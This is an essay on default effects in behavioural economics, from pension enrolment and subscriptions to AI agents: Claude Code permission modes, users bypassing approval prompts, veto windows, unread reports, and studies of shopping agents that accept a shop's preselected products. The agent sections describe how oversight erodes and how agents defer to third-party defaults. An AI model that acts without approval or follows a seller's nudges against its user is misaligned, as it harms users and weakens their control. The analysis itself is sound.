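Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out defaults. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. In the 38 sets where people made a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points.

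The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that the default made people less likely to choose the option. Chance explains only about 2% of this variation, so someone planning a new default cannot safely expect 27 points. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and appeared smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold firmer views about the environment than about products.

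Research on people with firm views or good knowledge fits that suggestion. One experiment found that a default had no effect on whether environmental economists paid to offset their carbon emissions. Another found that a savings default made essentially no difference to low-income tax filers who already had strong plans for spending their refunds. Time may also matter, since *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that being the default gave an option little or no advantage when people took longer to decide.

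### Effort, implied recommendation and reference points

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default: changing it takes effort, they read it as a recommendation, and they treat it as the reference point for judging the other options. Several of these reasons can apply at once, so an experiment has to vary one while holding the others as steady as possible.

Researchers can test whether defaults work because switching takes effort by making switching easier and leaving the default unchanged. Carroll and colleagues describe Quick Enrollment, a scheme that let employees who had not joined a pension plan do so by signing a prepaid postcard with a savings rate and investments already filled in. Versions of the scheme raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. The card reduced thinking as well as paperwork, and people may have read the printed options as advice. Effort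 can't be the whole explanation, though, because people in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment could change their answer with one click, and the default still moved consent by 40 percentage points.

If people take a default as a recommendation, it should affect even those to whom it doesn't apply. Madrian and Shea found that after the company they studied began enrolling new hires automatically, employees who had joined the plan under other rules shifted their investments toward the default fund, but did not shift toward the default savings rate. Carroll and colleagues infer that employees took the default as advice about investments, which many understand poorly, but relied on their own judgement about how much to save.

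A default can also act as a reference point. People who think of the default as already theirs see the alternatives in terms of what they would lose, and losses tend to weigh more than equal gains. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) tested this by arbitrarily labelling one policy as the status quo, which made it more attractive. In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues found that a default influences which reasons people think of, and that prompting them to consider the options differently could weaken its effect.

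Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders judge how strongly the design behind each of their 58 results involved each of the three causes. Designs that suggested a recommendation or a status quo had larger effects, while effort made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied it much. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

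### Defaults set by someone with other interests

If people treat a default as advice, they should care who chose it. *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2015) tested this at the University of Bonn with 288 participants, half of whom set defaults for the other half.

In each of 50 rounds, the chooser had to guess whether a set of nine cards contained more red or more black. The chooser saw either two or five of the cards. The setter received a hint that was right 80% of the time, then made "more red" or "more black" the default. The chooser could accept the default or opt out and pick a colour. Choosers always earned money for a correct guess, but the setters' pay differed between groups, and everyone knew the rules.

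| How the setter earned money | Defaults that matched the setter's hint | Defaults accepted |
|---|---|---|
| When the chooser guessed correctly | 98% | 90% |
| Half of setters as above, half as below, and the chooser did not know which | 75% | 74% |
| When the chooser picked red, right or wrong | 56% | 58% |

Choosers were clearly more suspicious of setters who gained from a particular answer. The 58% overstates how much they trusted those setters, because a chooser who ignored the default and followed the visible cards would still agree with it about half the time by chance.

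When the default contradicted the chooser's own cards, choosers with stronger information than the setter almost always opted out, but those with weaker or similar information still accepted the self-interested default about 20% of the time. Choosers whose information was about as good as the setter's would have made better decisions by ignoring self-interested defaults altogether. People who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were especially likely to make this mistake.

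The participants knew exactly how the setter earned money and saw the right answer after every round. Customers rarely have either advantage, so defaults chosen to benefit the setter could mislead them more often than they did in the experiment. But a wrong guess in the experiment cost only about 50 cents, and people may be more careful with larger sums.

A further experiment showed that implied recommendation does not fully explain the effect. In the published version of the research, *Communicating through Defaults* (2025), people followed defaults more often than advice containing equally good information.

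### Why people postpone a worthwhile change

In the simplest model, a person leaves a default when the expected gain from switching outweighs the effort and expense of switching now. Many people keep the default even when the gain is much larger, which a model of procrastination can explain.

Suppose an employee loses $20 a month by staying at the default savings rate. Changing the rate would take a tedious evening, which the employee would pay $60 to avoid. Switching would save $240 over a year, so it is worth the effort.

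Each month, though, the employee compares switching today with switching next month. Switching today costs $60. Waiting a month costs $80, which is $60 for the same tedious evening plus another $20 lost. Someone who gives next month's costs full weight will switch today. But suppose the employee has *present bias* and gives every future cost only 70% of the weight of an immediate one. Waiting then feels like it costs $56 (0.7 × $80), which is less than $60, so the employee puts off switching. The same thing happens every month, and after a year the employee has lost $240 without ever deciding to keep the default.

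If *c* is the dollar value of the effort of switching, *L* is the monthly loss, and β is the weight given to future effort and losses, the employee postpones whenever β(*c* + *L*) is less than *c*. In this example, that happens if the monthly loss is below about $25.70. A colleague losing $30 a month would switch at once, because waiting would feel like losing 0.7 × $90 = $63, more than the $60 of effort needed to switch now. The colleague ends up better off despite having the worse default, because the employee loses $240 and still faces the tedious evening.

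The example assumes that the employee always expects to act next month. Someone who correctly foresaw the repeated delays would wait a month at most. Even an employee without present bias should wait if next month will be quieter and switching will then cost only $30, because $30 plus a $20 loss is less than $60. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the cost varies over time and employees predict their own behaviour correctly, yet present bias still causes harmful delay. Their data also fit the prediction about larger losses, since employees who eventually chose higher savings rates tended to enrol sooner.

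Forgetting is another possible reason for delay, but reminders did little in one test. Carroll and colleagues looked at 1,503 employees who had not enrolled in a pension and were sent a survey about pensions, which served as a reminder. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered the survey enrolled, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer.

### Subscriptions that renew until somebody cancels

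A subscription that renews automatically makes continued payment the default. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) used payment card records to study how many subscribers want to continue. It examined what happened when a bank replaced a customer's card, since the old card number stops working and the customer often has to enter a new one to keep the service.

Subscription cancellations rose sharply when customers' payment cards were replaced and they had to enter new card details to keep a service. This suggests that many had been paying for services they no longer valued enough to renew. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what sellers would earn if every subscriber considered each month whether to renew.

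Replacement cards usually arrive for reasons unrelated to a subscription, so the comparison is a good natural experiment. But customers whose subscriptions lapsed had not necessarily decided to leave. Some may have liked the service but never got round to entering the new card number, in which case inertia would have ended some subscriptions as well as prolonging others. The revenue estimates also depend on how attentive customers are modelled.

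Card replacement had a large effect, but the pension survey had almost none. This is perhaps because people can ignore a survey without immediate consequences, whereas a customer who ignores a rejected card may lose the service.

### When requiring a choice works better

*Active choice* is a design with no default, in which the person must choose before continuing. Carroll and colleagues studied a large US financial services firm that had unintentionally used something very close to it. Until November 1997, the firm required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The form came in a packet with legally required paperwork, and only about 5% of employees failed to return it. The firm then moved to a telephone system, under which employees stayed out unless they called.

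Carroll and colleagues compared people hired between January and July 1997, who had to state whether they wanted to join their employer's 401(k) plan, with people hired in the same months of 1998, who were left out of the plan unless they called to enrol.

| | Had to choose | Had to call to join |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled after three months | 69% | 41% |
| Average savings rate after nine months, counting non-savers as zero | 4.8% of pay | 3.6% of pay |

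The difference in enrolment narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half. Employees who had to call took about 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that those required to decide reached in three months. Having to decide quickly did not appear to make people careless, since they chose savings rates similar to those of comparable employees after 30 months under the telephone system.

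At the same time, the firm switched from paper to telephone, added loans and offered more funds. Carroll and colleagues think the new plan features made joining more attractive, in which case the comparison understates the effect of active choice. They could not isolate the effect of dropping paper. The firm never tried automatic enrolment, so its records show that active choice beat an opt-in default, but not whether it would beat an opt-out one.

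Carroll and colleagues base that comparison on their model, in which active choice does best when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate. A group of 100 employees like the one in the earlier example can illustrate why. The tedium of choosing a savings rate costs each of them the equivalent of $60. Anyone who wants a rate other than the default loses $20 a month by keeping it, but puts off changing it all year.

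| Employees who want a different rate | First-year loss with the default | Cost of making everyone choose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| 25 of 100 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 50 of 100 | $12,000 | $6,000 |

The default costs less than active choice when nearly everyone wants the same thing, because active choice wastes the time of people the default would have suited. The default would also cost less in the last row if nobody procrastinated, because the 50 dissatisfied employees would switch at once, for $3,000 in total, and the other 50 would do nothing.

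Carroll and colleagues also find that the best default may sit at one end of the range instead of in the middle when what suits people varies widely but they procrastinate only moderately. Such a default suits some people well and is so unsuitable for others that they change it immediately, whereas a middling default can leave more people mildly dissatisfied and putting off a change.

Active choice depends on people knowing what they want. Carroll and colleagues recommend it for savings rates, but they recommend a well-chosen default for investments, where savers often make poor decisions. An employer could do both by requiring employees to choose a savings rate and investing the money in a default fund unless they choose another.

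Active choice does not always increase participation either. In a 2014 working paper, Kessler and Roth reported that registrations fell when California began requiring an explicit answer to its organ donation question. They also found that people were less willing to donate the organs of someone who had answered "no" than of someone who had not signed up. An explicit refusal is clearer evidence of a person's wishes than silence, which helps others respect those wishes but can reduce the number of donors.

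### Publication bias and smaller long-run savings

Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. Researchers have disputed how much this bias inflates the measured effect of *nudges*, such as defaults, which change how choices are presented without removing any options. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, along with signs of publication bias. In response, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied a stronger correction, which reduced the average to 0.04.

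The reply seriously challenges claims that nudges work in general, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect. Maier and colleagues averaged results across very different techniques, including reminders and information labels. For the group that includes defaults, their corrected result was inconclusive. They also noted that results varied enough that some nudges could work even if the average one does not.

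Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the default studies they analysed for publication bias. One method suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advised caution about these checks because the results varied so much, and any exact average is probably unreliable. The best evidence that defaults can have large effects comes from company records like those Madrian and Shea studied. Selective publication may influence which companies' records become well known, but it could not by itself produce a 49-point rise in participation at one company.

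A different correction concerns what happens to pension savings later. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees in nine 401(k) plans and allowed for three things that earlier estimates had mostly left out:

- Employees often change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions.
- Many withdraw a large part of their savings when they leave.
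- Many opt out of *auto-escalation*, a default that raises the savings rate each year.

With these included, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income and auto-escalation by another 0.3%. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* gives the earlier estimate for automatic enrolment as 2.2%. For someone earning $50,000, the estimated extra saving from automatic enrolment falls from $1,100 a year to about $300.

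A default can become less effective over time, as happened with auto-escalation, which raises employees' retirement saving rates on a schedule. Only 40% of the employees subject to it had their rate go up on the first scheduled date, and more opted out later. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, compares employees hired before and after firms introduced auto-enrollment and auto-escalation together. The difference in saving between the two groups fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers used people's actual behaviour.

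Choi and colleagues' findings are consistent with those of Madrian and Shea, who measured participation within about a year of hiring. A default can determine whether nearly half of new employees join a plan and still add little to their wealth years later. This distinction matters for policy because a 2022 law requires most new US plans to use both automatic enrolment and auto-escalation, according to the NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*.

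### Whether telling people weakens a default

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) found that a default still influenced people's choices, whether they were told about it before or after choosing. The study tested an argument made by critics of nudges, that defaults work because people do not notice them. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which medical treatments someone would want if too ill to say. The default favoured prolonging life for some and comfort for others. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers.

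Disclosure might even strengthen a default. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* argues that people may trust someone more for admitting an attempt to influence them, and so be more willing to follow the default.

Participants in the medical study had no obvious reason to think the researchers would profit from either answer. In the Bonn experiment, choosers accepted far fewer defaults from self-interested setters, which suggests that people respond more strongly to learning about a conflict of interest. A company that discloses only that an option is preselected may therefore change few decisions. If it also discloses what it earns from the option, it may change more, though probably not everyone's.

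## How defaults shape the oversight of agents

By the summer of 2026, most Claude Code users had at least partly moved away from the default setting, Manual mode, whereas most employees who are automatically enrolled in a savings plan at first keep the rate their employer picked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes Manual mode as "purposefully conservative". In August, Anthropic began replacing it with auto mode as the default. Users have very different reasons to switch away from each of these defaults.

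### How users left the old default

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand to allow shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned on bypassPermissions, which turns off nearly all approval prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypassPermissions.

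If these percentages describe the same group of users, at most 38% had kept every prompt. The 62% figure exaggerates how far people went, because it includes anyone who chose "don't ask again" once for a harmless test command. The handwritten rules are more worrying, because 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If both figures are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule wrote one that allowed almost any command.

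The available options partly explain this. Anthropic released auto mode in March as a preview on some plans and opened it to everyone only on 10 July. Before then, many people who were tired of prompts could only write rules or turn off the checks. The June figures therefore show that people wanted fewer prompts, but not that they wanted no oversight. Gusto, a software company that Anthropic presents as a satisfied customer, adopted auto mode because prompts were driving its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

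### The change of default in August 2026

From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default, unless their mode was set another way. Anthropic justified the change mainly with the tester study in which the automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

| Before the change, the user | After the change | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
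| Had set nothing and read each prompt | Sessions start in auto mode, with one notice | The reviewer replaces a careful person |
| Had set nothing but allowed all Python commands | Sessions start in auto mode, which ignores that rule | The reviewer checks commands that used to run freely |
| Had chosen another starting mode in personal settings | Claude Code may ask once whether to switch | None, if the user declines |
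| Launches each session with a command that turns on bypassPermissions | The launch command still decides | None |
| Works under a mode that an administrator has fixed | The administrator's setting still decides | None |

The change probably helped most the people who had stayed in Manual mode with very broad rules. Those who launch sessions with the checks off arguably needed it most, but it helped them least.

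Enterprise customers, and developers using the model through its API or a cloud provider, at first had to opt in to the new default. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists their sessions as starting in Manual mode. Anthropic said the opt-in period gave administrators time to review the change, and it planned to extend the default to these users within about a month.

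That extension came with version 2.1.283, which Anthropic had issued by 4 November, according to its release notes. It covers sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic says the main exception is for organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, whose sessions still start in Manual. Unattended runs started by scripts also start in Manual unless someone sets another mode.

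### Why people leave one default and keep the other

An agent that asks for approval by default takes a little of the user's time at every prompt. The model of procrastination that explains why employees keep a poor savings rate also predicts when these interruptions will lead a user to change the default.

Suppose that changing the setting takes two minutes, and that a developer gives time lost tomorrow 70% of the weight of time lost today. The developer will put off the change as long as keeping the default takes less than about 51 seconds a day. If each prompt takes three seconds, 18 prompts a day are enough to pass that threshold. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day loses five minutes and switches at once, while one who gets five loses 15 seconds and may never switch.

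Most prompts for shell commands also offer a switch to auto mode. When the agent presents a plan, the first option is to approve it and continue in auto mode. A user in auto mode can return to Manual with one keystroke, but Claude Code shows this option far less often.

A default that lets an agent act without approval does no harm on most days, even for someone who should change it. Suppose a developer working on a company's live database would get ten approval prompts a day and spend 15 seconds reading each. Auto mode saves the developer 2.5 minutes a day. But suppose also that once in 500 working days the agent does damage that takes 40 hours to repair, and that the developer's own review would have prevented it. The repair averages 4.8 minutes a day over that period, which is 2.3 minutes more than auto mode saves. The developer should switch back to Manual, but on 499 of the 500 days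 notices only the time saved.

If this is right, people will turn off a default that makes the agent ask for approval, even where it protects them, and will stay with one that lets the agent act without asking, even where it doesn't suit them. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has yet shown it for agents. Users may stay in auto mode because they prefer it, and the tester study gives most of them a decent reason to. Anthropic published its settings data a week before the change, so it doesn't cover how many people later switched back.

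To settle the question, Anthropic could randomly start some new users in Manual and others in auto mode, then record which mode each person uses two months later. The results would be most informative for people who change production systems, because Anthropic advises them to review the agent's actions themselves. If they mostly stay in the mode they started in, the default is determining their choice. If both groups end up with the same mix of modes, preference matters more. Knowing what makes people leave auto mode would also help. The model predicts that more people will leave after a visible accident, but that people with access to a live database will leave about as often as people without it.

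The staggered rollout allows a rougher test, because enterprise sessions still started in Manual for some time after 14 August. But companies also differ from individual subscribers in their training, rules and projects, so a difference between the groups would be hard to interpret.

### What an unchanged setting shows about consent

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, describes moving all work to auto mode in June, knowing what the mode did and accepting the blame if something went wrong. Since 14 August, someone who has never thought about permissions can have the same setting by default, so the setting alone doesn't show whether a user chose it.

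Leaving a default setting unchanged is weak evidence that a user prefers it. Suppose that, of 100 users, 60 would choose auto mode if asked and 40 would choose Manual. All start in auto mode, and 80% of those who would prefer Manual never get round to switching. That leaves 92 people in auto mode, 32 of whom would have chosen Manual. Learning that a user has left the setting alone therefore raises the chance that they prefer auto mode from 60% to only 65%.

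A user's answer to a direct question is better evidence of what they want than a default they left unchanged. But Claude Code puts its one-time question to people who had already set a different default, and gives only a notice to those who had set nothing. This respects existing choices, but it doesn't ask the people whose wishes are least clear. Asking every new user to pick a mode would take each of them perhaps ten seconds and would record an actual choice, though many would probably click the first option.

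Suppose the household's agent came with "replace out-of-stock items without asking" switched on, and the family never opened that menu. The provider could reasonably let the agent swap one $9 coffee for another, because the loss is small and the family can return the tin. But the unchanged setting is a poor reason to make the family pay for the $38 tin. It is at most weak evidence that they accepted the rule, and one can infer almost nothing from it about that purchase or about who should pay for a mistake.

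Likewise, a developer who stayed in Manual mode, the cautious default, did not necessarily want to approve every command. They may simply not have found the settings file.

### How much weight a provider's default deserves

Anthropic's default deserves some weight as a recommendation. The company has tested its reviewer on thousands of actions, which no individual user could do. It also uses auto mode as the default for its own staff, so it bears some of the risk.

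Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours, and longer runs generally mean more use of its models. In August it stopped charging subscribers for the extra processing the reviewer needs, which removed one reason to distrust the recommendation, but its larger interest in longer runs remains. In the Bonn card experiment, people who were as well informed as the self-interested setter would have done better to ignore the default.

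By that standard, a user should give Anthropic's default considerable weight as evidence of how often the reviewer catches dangerous commands, but hardly any as evidence of how much damage an error would do in the user's own project. Some customers in Anthropic's promotional article on auto mode already make this distinction. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own code but returns to manual review before the agent sends comments on a colleague's work. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

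Anthropic chose these three customers to promote the product, and all of them are specialists. Their examples show that people can keep a default and make sensible exceptions to it, but not how many ordinary users do.

### Defaults a designer has to choose

The starting mode is only one of the choices a provider makes for people who don't change the settings. The table lists four others for an agent like the household's.

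| Choice | If the default lets the agent continue | If the default stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access on the first day | The agent can reach accounts it doesn't need | The agent can't finish some tasks |
| No reply during a veto window | A bad order goes through | The milk doesn't arrive |
| Nobody reads the reports | The agent runs unsupervised for months | The agent pauses although nothing is wrong |
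| The policy reaches its end date | An outdated rule stays in force | A useful rule lapses |

Users will usually notice the problems in the last column within days, because something they wanted did not happen, but they may never notice those in the middle column. This favours stopping as the default when the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. But stopping people too often can lead them to remove the checks altogether, as happened with Claude Code.

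#### Access on the first day

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a case for narrow initial access in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 in which people described using OpenClaw. Among people who posted about what the agent could do by itself, 77.3% were getting what they cared about, compared with 44.4% of those who posted about what it could access. When people who posted about access mentioned a consequence, the most common was exposure to risk, at 30%.

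These users mostly described access they had granted, not harm they had suffered. One complained that OpenClaw's default configuration accepted connections from anywhere, so anyone who found the machine's address could control the agent. A log of the agent's actions would not reveal this problem, because the agent has done nothing wrong. Other users kept expanding the agent's access, and one planned to give it a phone number and a debit card.

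Ma and colleagues conclude that an agent should start with narrow access and let users widen it, showing them at that moment what the agent will be able to reach. They concede that their data don't show this would have prevented an incident. The posts come from early adopters, one person may have written many of them, and the pattern of users widening access rests on a close reading of a small sample. The stronger argument for starting with narrow access is that users are more likely to notice when an agent has too little access than when it has too much. A household may never learn that its agent can read its medical emails, though it will soon notice if the agent can't see the water bill.

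Narrow access works only if widening it is easy and the change lasts. Users in the same study objected more to being asked again about something they had approved, or on a screen they could not see, than to being asked at all. Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval last within the scope the user gave it, and that the agent send requests through the channel the user already uses to talk to it. For the household, the agent could send a text message offering to add the water company, which would be much safer than a button that connects every account.

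Some products still give agents broad access by default and warn the user about it. Since 3 November, Claude Code has shown a warning when a new scheduled task in the cloud receives connections to outside services that the user did not request, with instructions for removing them. Leaving those connections out by default would protect people who never read the warning.

#### Silence and unread reports

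An agent should treat silence during the veto window as permission when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*. Here *p* is the chance that an action nobody replied to is unwanted, *H* is the harm if the agent takes an unwanted action, and *D* is the harm from not doing something the user wanted.

Suppose 5% of the household's unanswered grocery notices describe a bad basket, which wastes $38, while a missed delivery means a trip to the shop, which costs $15. Going ahead costs $1.90 on average and holding back costs $14.25, so the agent should go ahead with the order. Now suppose the agent announces a $2,000 payment to a new company. If there is again a 5% chance that the payment is unwanted, and the late fee for a genuine bill is $25, going ahead costs $100 on average and holding back costs $23.75, so the agent should wait.

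Claude Code mostly treats silence as a refusal. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped the agent's question boxes from continuing automatically when nobody answered, although users can turn that behaviour back on. When nobody is present, Claude Code denies any action that needs an approval it doesn't have. It also denies an action if the automated reviewer on Anthropic's servers returns no verdict. This suits software, where a stopped job can usually restart the next day, but it would suit a grocery order less well.

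Unread reports are harder to handle, because opening a report doesn't prove that anyone read it. One option is to limit how much the agent can do between signs of human attention. Claude's desktop app, for example, limits how many messages a coding session can send to the user's other sessions before the user types something. Anthropic raised that limit from 10 to 20 in November. A household's agent could start asking about each grocery order after four weekly summaries had gone unopened, so the family would still get its groceries but someone would have to look at each order.

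### Renewing the household's policy

Even a carefully written rule goes out of date. Suppose 100 households each have a one-year policy for groceries and bills. In 20 of them, circumstances have changed, perhaps because a child has left home, and the old rules now waste $15 a month. When the year ends, the provider can either renew each policy unless the household objects or end it unless the household renews it.

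If silence renews the policy and 4 of the 20 households correct their rules in response to the notice, the other 16 will waste $180 each over the next year.

If each household must choose, suppose 90 of the 100 answer in time. Eighteen of those 90 have outdated rules; 12 correct them and 6 click "renew" without thinking. The policies of the other 10 households lapse, costing each a $25 late fee and a $15 trip to the shop. Those households then return and set their rules properly. Answering takes $5 worth of time.

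| Cost for 100 households | Renews unless they object | Ends unless they renew |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent answering | $20 | $500 |
| Lapses | $0 | $400 |
| Outdated rules over the next year | $2,880 | $1,080 |
| Total | $2,900 | $1,980 |

Requiring a choice is cheaper here by about $9 a household. But all the inputs are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the result. If only 10 households had outdated rules, the two designs would cost almost the same ($1,450 and $1,440). With 20, renewal by silence becomes cheaper once a lapse costs more than $132. A missed grocery order will not cost that much, but a missed home insurance payment could cost far more.

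Active choice suits a new employee with a form to return, but an agent works while its user is elsewhere, so the provider has to decide what the agent should do if the user doesn't answer. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to keep paying bills for another 30 days but ask about each grocery order. In the example, this would save the $250 in late fees, while the two households that had outdated rules and did not reply would waste at most $30.

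The reminder also has to reach someone. Since 4 November, Claude Code has printed a warning in the output of scripted runs, starting ten days before the user's stored login expires. If the script runs overnight and nobody reads its output, the user may learn of the expiry only when a job doesn't run. A message to the user's phone would be more likely to reach them.

Providers may prefer to treat a customer's silence as renewal, because a company paid monthly for an agent's service gains when customers forget to cancel, as other subscription sellers do. An annual date is also a crude trigger. Requiring the agent to ask when spending patterns change, or when a bill arrives from a new address, would catch some outdated policies months earlier.

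### When the agent accepts someone else's default

When a household lets an agent do its shopping, the agent also decides whether to accept the shop's defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when a shop has already selected a product. They built a simulated online grocery and sent it 3,600 agents running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent chose between two products in six categories, such as coffee and milk.

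The shop preselected one product in each category for some agents, and for others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the shop favoured, so an agent unaffected by the design would pick the favoured one half the time. They also ran each model with step-by-step reasoning turned off and with it set to high.

| Share choosing the favoured product | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
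|---|---|---|
| Shop favours neither | About 50% | About 50% |
| Shop preselects it | 92% | 86% |
| Shop labels it as highest in customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened that of the label. Models differed widely, though. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 always kept it. Overall, the agents followed both cues more than people did in the earlier experiment that this one was based on.

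The agents were not necessarily making mistakes. They were told to select their "preferred product" and knew nothing about the user's tastes or budget. Keeping the preselected product is harmless when the two products are similar and the agent has no reason to choose between them. The effect might be smaller for a household that had asked for the cheapest coffee, but the experiment did not test this. Newer models may also behave differently.

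An earlier experiment, reported in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), did include right and wrong answers. Models played a game in which they could pay to reveal the contents of several baskets before picking one. When the game offered a default basket, people ended up with it 88% of the time, and three of the eight models, all now old, took it every time. Most of the models accepted the default even when another basket was better. They still earned about 179 points a game, against 175 for people, because the designers had made the default the basket with the most prizes.

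Online shops set defaults that serve their own interests. Suppose the household's agent places eight orders a month, and the shop always preselects a brand that costs $3 more than an equally good one. An agent that keeps the preselected brand 86% to 92% of the time would buy it about seven times a month, compared with four if it chose at random. Checks on the payee and the weekly total would not catch the extra $9 a month. If the shop preselected repeat delivery instead, a single unnoticed checkbox could commit the household to months of purchases.

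A person at the checkout might wonder why the shop had ticked the box, much as people in the Bonn experiment distrusted default-setters who stood to gain. Neither experiment with agents tested whether agents show the same suspicion. If the household also left the agent's own settings at their defaults, the purchase could go through without anyone having made a choice.

Halimeh and colleagues suggest that developers publish how susceptible their models are to such designs, and that shops label preselected options in a form agents can read. Shops have little reason to label their own persuasion unless a regulator makes them. A more practical suggestion is to check the agent's choice again, against the user's stated criteria, before any important action. The criteria have to be specific enough for this to work, and "the usual groceries" doesn't settle which of two unfamiliar coffees to buy.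 The household could add "if the usual brand is out of stock, buy the cheapest similar one", and have the agent clear every preselected option before it fills the basket. A rule that the agent must never sign up for repeat deliveries would cover the most expensive case, provided the software that enforces the rule can recognise a repeat delivery on the shop's page.
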